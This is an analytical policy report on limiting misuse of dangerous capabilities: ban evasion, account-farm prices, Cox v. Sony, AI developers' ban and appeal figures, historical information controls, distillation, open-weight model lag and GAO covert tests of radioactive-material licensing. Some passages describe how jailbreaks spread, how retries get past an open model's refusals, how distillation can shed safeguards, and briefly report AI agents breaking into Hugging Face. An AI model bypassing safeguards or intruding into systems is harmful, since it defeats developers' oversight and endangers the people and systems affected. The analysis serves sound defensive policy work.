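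Even a good detector can produce mostly false matches when few new users are returning abusers. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 new accounts belong to banned users, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 800 returning abusers and 4,950 honest people, so about 86 percent of its matches are wrong. A match should therefore usually lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

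### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts. In each pair, moderators banned one account, its owner created another, and moderators banned that one too. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the first ban. But the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days, so ending a search for linked accounts after a week would miss many of them.

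Returning users' first accounts were active for a median of 18 days and their second accounts for 3.5 days. In 31.8 percent of pairs, though, the second account outlasted the first. These users had become more restrained in their language, but they were more likely than other evaders to return to the pages they had edited before. Some had apparently learned to attract less attention without changing their goals.

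Niverthi and colleagues also trained software to recognize returning users by their behavior. The software compared a new account with a banned one after the new account had made three edits. Given a returning user and a harmless newcomer, it rated the returning user as more suspicious about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This can help moderators decide which accounts to check first, but it is far too inaccurate for banning people automatically.

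The data include only evaders whom moderators caught twice, so these figures probably make evasion look easier to detect than it is. The data leave out users who hid their identity well and those who returned and behaved. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit statistics indicating that the site's volunteer moderators identify only about 10 percent of evaders.

### What happened after Reddit's bans

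Reddit has also banned whole communities, beginning with five in 2015 for harassment. Members generally kept their accounts and could still use the rest of the site. According to *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), studies of the 2015 bans found that many members used Reddit less, and that those who stayed became less toxic in other communities. Attempts to replace the banned communities on Reddit largely failed.

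Some members of banned Reddit communities moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that when Reddit banned a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory in September 2018, Voat had its most new registrations in a day since 2015. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that QAnon members who left Reddit completely were more active and more toxic on Voat than people from a banned community unrelated to conspiracies. The QAnon members also kept interacting with many of the same people. Even so, both communities became smaller and less active.

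The bans therefore worked fairly well for Reddit and somewhat less well for the internet as a whole. People who post abuse want an audience, and they reach fewer people on a smaller site. A ban from an AI service may have a weaker effect, because someone who wants help writing malware needs only a capable model.

### What a new account costs

Many websites text a code to the applicant's phone to make fake accounts harder to open. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell a way around this check. Researchers at Cambridge track these businesses' prices for more than 500 platforms in an index described in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

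The average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93) to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Such rules can evidently raise prices a lot, since a verification cost 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. But $4.93 is very little for someone running a profitable scam.

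The phone numbers sold for verifying accounts often don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At the lower rate, a buyer who pays for every attempt needs about five attempts to get one account, so each account costs about five times the very small price of one attempt.

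These prices cover only a phone check. Accounts that look more trustworthy cost more, and one website lists Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300, according to DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*. DomainTools also found a shop selling TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. Advertised prices are weak evidence of what buyers pay or whether the accounts work.

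### When a ban deters

A ban deters someone from returning when the cost of a new account (C) plus the expected loss from early detection (pL) exceeds what the abuse would bring in if the account lasted as long as usual (G). The condition is C + pL > G, where p is the chance of early detection and L is the part of the gain that early detection would take away.

Suppose an abuser makes $10 a day and an account usually lasts 20 days, so G is $200. With early detection, the developer closes the account after one day, so L is $190. The costs in the next table are invented but plausible.

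| New account | Cost (C) | Chance of early detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with a phone check | $1 | Not even 100% is enough |
| Paid, with a $20 subscription | $21 | More than 94% |
| Identity-verified, through a paid recruit | $150 | More than 26% |

With a free account, the abuser spends $1 and makes $10 on the first day, so they profit from returning even if the developer always catches them that evening. To prevent this, the developer would have to detect them within hours or limit what new accounts can do. Such limits cost the developer little, but they hinder every honest new user.

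A subscription fee deters an abuser only if the developer catches nearly every returning account early, and a stolen card would remove most of that cost. Identity verification is a much stronger deterrent. It also lets the developer refuse the same person next time, so the abuser needs a new recruit for every account, which the formula doesn't include.

None of these costs would deter someone who expects to make a fortune. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. A ban can interrupt an attack by such a group, but the developer has to rely mainly on the model's refusals.

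The gain from returning also depends on the alternatives. If another company's model would bring the abuser $9 a day, returning to the first one is worth only an extra $1 a day, and even a modest cost may keep them away. In that case the ban has mostly moved the abuse to another model rather than stopped it.

### Repeat infringers and Cox v. Sony

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 can protect internet providers and companies that host customers' files from damages when their customers infringe copyright. To qualify, a company must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of ending service to repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The law doesn't specify how many violations make someone a repeat infringer. A company doesn't break a rule by keeping such customers, but it may lose its protection.

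The internet provider Cox had such a policy but followed it poorly. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that Cox had for a time routinely reconnected customers soon after cutting them off. Music companies then sued Cox in a separate case, relying on more than 163,000 notices of infringement. They argued that Cox kept known infringers as customers to collect their subscription fees, while disconnecting customers who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

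On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox on the remaining question, contributory liability, or responsibility for helping someone else infringe. A provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, and continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority had narrowed liability too far (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

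The ruling gives internet providers much less reason to remove repeat infringers, because they have less need for the protection they get by having a removal policy. It also protects bystanders, since a household or small business usually shares one connection, and a provider that cuts off a teenager for pirating music also cuts off his parents. A cloud company, by contrast, can often remove one file or server and leave the rest of the account alone.

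The case concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle what an AI developer owes the victims of a customer it knows to be a criminal. Other laws may set a different standard. A developer also sees its customers' requests, so it would have more trouble than Cox arguing that it only provides a connection.

### What AI developers report

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network may include many accounts, and OpenAI often describes them only as a "cluster" or a "small set". Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic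 also attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a distillation campaign to Alibaba.

Neither company's reports give the share of banned users who return, but they describe several who did or may have. OpenAI calls a Russian influence operation named Stop News "recidivist". When it reappeared, it was using ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. In 2024, OpenAI removed an operation it called A2Z, and it later linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed among its own users. OpenAI could make that link because Anthropic had published enough detail, which is a good argument for sharing such information.

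In June 2026 OpenAI found that a social media account linked to a newly banned operation had posted some of the same images as an operation OpenAI had described the previous October. It considered this too little evidence to prove a connection, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Any count of returning users would therefore depend heavily on how much evidence the developer required.

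Some abusers don't need to regain access after a ban because they can use other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI banned the account, but the ban couldn't undo that campaign.

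Abusers who use stolen access are harder to keep out. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political organizations for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software reach a model. The hacker mixed his requests with those of the keys' rightful owners, so the abuse appeared under their names. Banning those customers would have punished the victims. It is better to cancel the stolen key and help its owner replace it, but the hacker can then switch to another key.

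### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals, which give some idea of how often it bans accounts by mistake. The January and July editions of its transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover the two most recent half-years.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
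| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose about as much, but the number of bans Anthropic overturned rose about 25-fold. The additional bans may have been less accurate, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

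The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4 percent of all bans, but the error rate may be higher, because most banned users never appealed and some honest people among them may have given up or switched to another service. The 10.6 percent success rate among appeals may overstate the error rate for all bans, since wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

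Some correct bans remove people who aren't dangerous. Anthropic also bans people for opening an account in a country where it doesn't offer its services, and a student could break that rule without planning to misuse the model.

A wrongly banned user may lose a paid service, months of saved work and a tool their job depends on. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It has warned that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. If Anthropic puts an organization on hold, members can lose the access they have through it even when their own accounts are in good standing, but they can request a review.

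Appeals are especially hard for people whom a developer has mistaken for returning abusers, because someone else committed the original misconduct. A woman who bought a used laptop can't explain requests that its previous owner made. The developer could tell her that the match involved her device and ask for proof of purchase without revealing its exact detection method.

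## Why controls on information differ from controls on physical goods

A user banned from an AI model keeps the answers they have already saved, whereas a customer cut off by a pharmacy eventually runs out of pills. Some people conclude from this that controls on information are bound to fail, even where controls on goods work reasonably well.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. People use up physical goods. A patient who takes a pill has one fewer and must eventually return to the pharmacy, but someone can follow the same instructions a thousand times and still have them. Economists call information nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.
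2. Owners can count physical goods. A pharmacist who finds 90 pills where there should be 100 knows that ten are missing. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.
3. Another pill takes ingredients, equipment and work to make. Another copy of a file costs practically nothing.
4. Police can seize stolen pills. They can also seize a computer, but they can't tell how many copies of its files exist elsewhere.

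If all four premises hold, a leaking pharmacy loses only the pills that leak, whereas one leak can end control of information.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 laboratories each have a 1 percent chance per year of a leak. If they hold a drug, a leak happens about once every two years, and buyers get only the amount that leaked. If they hold a secret document, and whoever gets it posts it online, the chance that it is still secret is about 61 percent after one year (0.99^50) and about 8 percent after five. A number of trusted recipients that is acceptable for a drug may therefore be too high for a secret document.

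The weakest assumption here is that whoever gets the information will post it. A spy agency that steals a valuable file usually has good reason to keep it secret. Information can also lose its value. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers posted a hacking tool that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw a month earlier, which protected anyone who installed it. Many people hadn't, and in May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

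### Skill and pathogens

Some knowledge is hard to copy because nobody has written it down, and perhaps nobody could. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser from published designs. None succeeded without contact with people who had already built one.

The need for tacit knowledge may be one reason few people have made biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons in the early 1990s and failed. But the cult did make the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, so the need for skill hinders such groups but doesn't always stop them.

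An AI model could weaken this obstacle, because a user can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, as they might ask an experienced colleague. This help is easier to control than a manual, since the user has to keep coming back for it. Laboratory work also remains slow even when advice is easy to get. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating scientific ideas to approach zero while physical testing stays expensive, and they expect faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results. By the same reasoning, leaked hacking advice is likely to do harm sooner than leaked advice about pathogens, because an attacker can test an exploit on a laptop.

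Pathogens are a hard case because they are physical but copy themselves. In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for about 20 years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. It was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so many researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread worldwide, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

How easily something can multiply matters most for controlling it. Information usually multiplies more easily than physical goods, but contagious pathogens are an exception, and one release can end control as completely as a leaked file can. Even so, a laboratory needs skill and equipment to grow a pathogen and keep it alive, and officials can destroy the samples they find.

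### Encryption exports

Until late 1996, American arms export rules covered strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Companies usually had to limit ordinary software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a researcher in France used his institutions' spare computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in about eight days by trying possible values. Netscape could sell Americans a version with 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

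In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The State Department let people export a textbook containing encryption code but required a license for a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore printed its code as a set of books and legally shipped them to Europe. In 1997 more than 70 volunteers scanned the pages and corrected the errors, which took over 1,000 hours. The rule made exporting the code laborious, but only the first time, because anyone could then download the result.

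Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and challenged the export rules in court because they required him to get a license to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could now export retail products with encryption of any strength to most countries after a review, and programmers could post free source code once they had notified the government. The change gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but the case left no binding appeals court precedent.

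After a single leak, export controls could no longer keep PGP from determined users abroad, but they still affected everyone else. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for years that was weak. The controls probably kept a lot of foreign traffic readable for American intelligence.

Many websites also continued to support the weak encryption long after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a browser and a website make them use the old export-grade keys. With FREAK, the attacker could then break the website's key in several hours for about $100 in rented computing. Fixing the flaws required updates by many browser makers and website owners.

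### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't spread easily between humans. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. Both groups submitted papers to journals.

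That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. By then Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the papers. Officials could still restrict the full methods, but they could no longer keep secret that the experiment was possible.

The board wanted public health officials and qualified researchers to get the full methods privately, an arrangement similar to what AI developers now offer vetted users. Nobody could make the plan work, because someone would have had to decide who qualified, reach scientists in many countries quickly and trust every recipient with a document that was easy to forward. American export and freedom-of-information laws also made private sharing harder. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both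 papers in full after a delay.

In March the American board reconsidered, after it had received revised papers and Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his revised paper to the journal, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

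No known attack has used either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because repeating the work also takes rare skill and a secure laboratory. The dispute is better evidence about when to review such work, since reviewers had much more power over these experiments before they were funded than after the two finished papers had reached the journals.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

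In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then demanded their removal, arguing that posting them was an unlicensed arms export. The group complied, but other websites already had copies.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and lost its first attempt to resume publication. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow the files, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the group from putting the files back online. His order still allowed the group to mail the files within the United States, so it began selling them directly to American customers. The Commerce Department later took over responsibility for most such files, and its rules require a license to post certain ready-to-print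 gun files online.

Anyone who wanted the Liberator files could get them throughout this period. The rules may still have kept some of the files off popular, easily searched websites, which matters for people who act on impulse. Governments also kept other means of control, because someone with the files still needs a printer and ammunition, and possessing the finished gun is a crime in many countries.

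### What can leak from a hosted model

Governments in these disputes were mostly trying to control information that other people already had. A developer that hosts a model starts with more control, because the weights stay on guarded servers and users receive only the model's answers. How much of that control the developer loses depends on what leaks.

| Leak | What the outsider gets | What the developer can still do |
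|---|---|---|
| A saved answer | One result | Refuse further answers |
| A published jailbreak | A method that may work on many accounts | Block it for everyone at once |
| A distilled copy | Some of the model's abilities | Stop further collection |
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Sue, or help the police |

A **jailbreak** is itself information. One person may need weeks to find it, and thousands of others can then paste it in seconds. A hosted developer can block the method for every user with one update, although people keep the answers they got in the meantime. With an open-weight model, someone can train the refusals away once and post the altered version. Sometimes even that much effort is unnecessary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past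 this, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

**Weight theft** would end every control that depends on hosting, including logs, filters, access tiers and the power to withdraw the model. The thief's copy would keep working, as cracked versions of Cobalt Strike do, but it would get no updates and would still need expensive chips to run. Stealing the weights is also harder than copying a document. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take more than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing the transfer.

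### What distillation copies

**Distillation** works through ordinary use of the service. The distiller sends the original model, called the teacher, thousands or millions of prompts about the skills it wants to copy, such as programming, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to predict each word of those answers. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and reward the student for good ones. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader and of having it write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

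Outsiders who distill a model, by training a "student" model to imitate it, have less information to train on than the model's developer would. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* explains that outsiders typically get only the model's text, without its internal states or the probabilities it gave to other possible words.

<br>

Some distillers make up for part of this by training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

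The kind of ability also affects what a student model learns from its teacher. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained small teacher models on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, then trained four students on the teachers' answers to unrelated prompts. The students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 percent. Even students that saw only lists of numbers written by the teachers improved by about 3 points, so filtering answers by topic may not stop knowledge from reaching a student.

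The gains were small, though. GPQA questions have four options, so the students started at roughly the level of guessing, and they remained far below their teachers, which scored 57 and 65 percent. The students also came from the same model families as their teachers, and a rival training a different model might gain less from such indirect material. A distiller who asks directly about the target subject would presumably gain more.

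Mansurov and colleagues also taught teachers to refuse any request containing a secret trigger, which they did almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused about 1 percent of triggered requests, compared with 57.5 percent for students that also had access to the teachers' word probabilities. Refusing in response to a secret trigger differs from an ordinary safety refusal, but the result makes it plausible that a student won't learn behavior its training examples never show.

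This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A rival that collects only programming answers will get few refusals for its model to learn from. It will also get few dangerous answers, which is why Google DeepMind hopes that refusals might keep dangerous abilities out of the copy. Whether the copy can hack then depends on how far general programming skill carries over to hacking.

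Distillation also produces an imperfect copy of a model. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that it made a student model harder to tell apart from its teacher but left some detectable differences.

Distillation is attractive to companies that can't afford to match the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that takes weeks to detect such a campaign can stop it from growing but can't get back the answers already collected.

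Developers can also make the answers less useful for training, for example by hiding the model's reasoning. Honest users then lose a way to check how the model reached an answer.

### How much time a gate can buy

Even if nothing leaks, other developers will eventually release open-weight models with similar abilities. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction can keep an ability away from people who don't qualify for it. Epoch AI and AISI have both measured it. Newer figures come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

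| Measurement | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | General | 177 days |

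These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its later result suggested that the gap was closing. Barry's figure is higher than AISI's lower bound, but he used a different index and a newer model. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on 70 short tasks and almost 7 months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

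Single benchmarks can give a very different impression. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of writing exploits. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that can make them perform worse.

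All of these measurements show how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that how long open models will need to reach today's best closed model is a separate question that requires a forecast. The measured lag also grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model hadn't changed.

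Open models could take longer to match the models that developers restrict most. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. CAISI, a Commerce Department center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

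Restrictions on chips and distillation might also lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and reports that Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The nine-month figure is a press projection, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

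A planner could reasonably assume a delay of three to seven months for hacking, with a real chance of a longer one for the most capable models. Whether that is enough depends on how defenders use the time. A software company can fix many flaws in that period, but its customers also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The same delay would help much less in biology, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer. AISI also cautions that its figures cover only hacking, so the lag in biology may be quite different.

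An open-weight developer can also restrict access temporarily. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments. By October, Barry ranked it as the top open-weight model for hacking.

### Where model access is easier or harder to control

| | Drug or gun | Hosted model | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The seller rarely sees anything after the sale | The developer can log every request | Model |
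| Withdrawing it | Someone has to find and collect each item | The developer can close an account in seconds | Model |
| Adjusting it to the user | The seller can change the type or amount | The developer can permit some tasks and block others | Model |
| Scale | A doctor or dealer meets each customer | Software handles nearly every request | Drug or gun |
| Judging the purpose | A doctor can examine the patient | The developer mostly has text | Drug |
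| Passing it on | The giver has less left | The giver keeps a full copy of the answer | Drug or gun |
| Finding a substitute | Often illegal, expensive or dangerous | Often a free and legal download | Drug or gun |

The advantages in the first three rows depend on how the developer runs the service, and **logs** help only if the developer keeps and reads them. **Instant withdrawal** also means that a mistaken withdrawal takes effect immediately, as Fable 5's users found when the June export order shut it off. **Adjusting a model to each user** is perhaps the most valuable advantage, because a gun dealer can't sell a pistol that fires only in self-defense. But a developer can allow defensive work and block attacks only if its filters can distinguish them, and only as well as they do.

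**Scale** turns a small error rate into a large number of mistakes. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms for every billion harmless requests, too many for people to review. Scale also helps attackers, because one person with an automated program can make more requests in an hour than a doctor shopper could in a lifetime of visits.

A customer's purpose is hard to judge in any of these fields, but a gun dealer or pharmacist can at least observe the customer. An attacker who writes to an AI model can claim to be a hospital's security tester, and a developer that hasn't vetted the account has little to check the claim against.

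**Quick substitutes** are probably the most serious disadvantage of controls on information. People who lost access to OxyContin and turned to heroin had to find a dealer and risk arrest. Someone Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model, which may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it. Government reviews may not include these models either, because the White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

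Honest users benefit from the same substitutes. In July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. It needed no other company's approval to use the model, and no supplier could have cut off its access during the attack.

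## Measuring enforcement, leakage and the burden on users

A developer can't measure the full effect of a restriction from its own records, because users who switch to an open-weight model disappear from them. It can still learn a lot from those records about how well its controls work, if it divides each count by the right number.

| Measure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Malicious applicants whom the check stops | All malicious applicants |
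| Leakage rate | People using the capability without permission | Everyone using it |
| False denial rate | Legitimate people whom the developer refuses or removes | All legitimate applicants and users |
| Time to decision | Days from application to answer | All applications, including unanswered ones |
| Cost per approved user | What the developer and all applicants spend | Approved users |

A bad actor who passes vetting lowers the detection rate, while a stranger who gets in with a stolen password raises the leakage rate, so a program can do well on one and badly on the other. Both rates are hard to measure because successful attackers don't identify themselves. The developer knows how many attackers it stopped but not how many there were in total.

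The false denial rate is easy to confuse with the success rate of appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans in the second half of 2024, so about 4 percent of appeals succeeded. If Anthropic hid its appeal form, fewer bans would be overturned, but its decisions to ban users would be no more accurate.

Averages can hide long waits. Suppose a developer answers 90 of 100 applications in two days and leaves the other ten waiting for three months. If it averages only the finished cases, it will report an average wait of two days. Publishing the share of applications answered within two weeks, with the unanswered ones counted as late, would be more honest.

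Cost figures often leave out what applicants spend. If a developer pays $100,000 to review 1,000 applications and approves 800, it spends $125 per approved user. If each of the 1,000 applicants also spends three hours on the forms, and their time is worth $50 an hour, the total cost is about $313 per approved user.

Estimates of the burden on users can also leave out security. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026), from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposes new security rules for the most dangerous quantities of radioactive material. PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better* reports that less frequent refresher training would save about 960 license holders $70.9 million over ten years, or roughly $7,400 each per year. The same summary lists eight economic benefits of the proposal and no costs. A slightly higher chance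 of theft is harder to price than the hours staff spend in training.

### Few incidents or little looking

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, but a terrorist could put it in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported 4,512 events involving nuclear material from 2011 through 2020, including losses, leaks and overexposures, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). NRC officials knew of only 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism of high-risk material since 1990, or about one a year.

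People can report only what they notice. A hospital will probably notice a stolen device. A company that sells a device to someone with a forged license gets paid and finds no stock missing, so it has no incident to report.

The number of reported incidents depends on how many leaks happen and what share of them the program notices. A program that notices 3 percent of its 100 leaks reports three incidents, and so does a program that notices half of its six leaks. If the first program starts looking harder, its reported incidents will rise before they fall. A developer should therefore publish how thoroughly it looked for leaks along with what it found, for example by stating how many approved accounts its staff examined closely.

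### Three attempts to buy radioactive material

Covert tests are the best direct measure of detection because the testers know exactly how many attempts they made. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has covertly tested the controls on radioactive material in three investigations, reported in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

A customer needs a license that states how much radioactive material it may hold. Most states issue these licenses themselves, by agreement with the NRC. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The tests mainly concerned category 3 quantities, which can permanently injure someone who handles them unshielded for some hours.

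*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC, and the other to a state regulator, for a license covering machines of a kind used on construction sites. The NRC asked for some corrections and mailed a license about four weeks after the application, without visiting the company. Its guidance listed 12 ways to check an applicant, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if nothing looked suspicious.

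The investigators then altered the license to remove the quantity limit and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a bulk discount. The application to the state failed because the examiner said she would visit the company's office, and the company didn't have one.

The NRC suspended licensing while it worked out a remedy. NRC (2007) announced that new applicants would have to meet its staff in person once licensing resumed. It also called the risk small, comparing the radiation from a bomb made with these machines to that from a CAT scan. An independent panel later found that the investigators had succeeded partly because the NRC had published every step of its checks, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008).

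The next test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), was of the visits. In 2015, investigators rented vacant space for three fictitious companies and left it bare so that a careful inspector would refuse them a license. Two regulators did. In the third case, a state reviewer skipped some required steps and handed over the license at the end of the visit, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. With that license and an altered copy, the investigators got two manufacturers to agree to supply amounts that together reached category 2.

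The state revoked the license and the NRC retrained examiners, but the NRC still considered its regulations adequate.

For the third test, the investigators avoided the licensing offices. They set up five shell companies with websites and forged licenses from images they found online, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American vendors shipped category 3 quantities, one for delivery in November 2021 and the other in March 2022. The investigators refused both packages on arrival. A foreign vendor stopped another purchase by asking the state regulator whether the license was real, though American rules didn't require it to ask.

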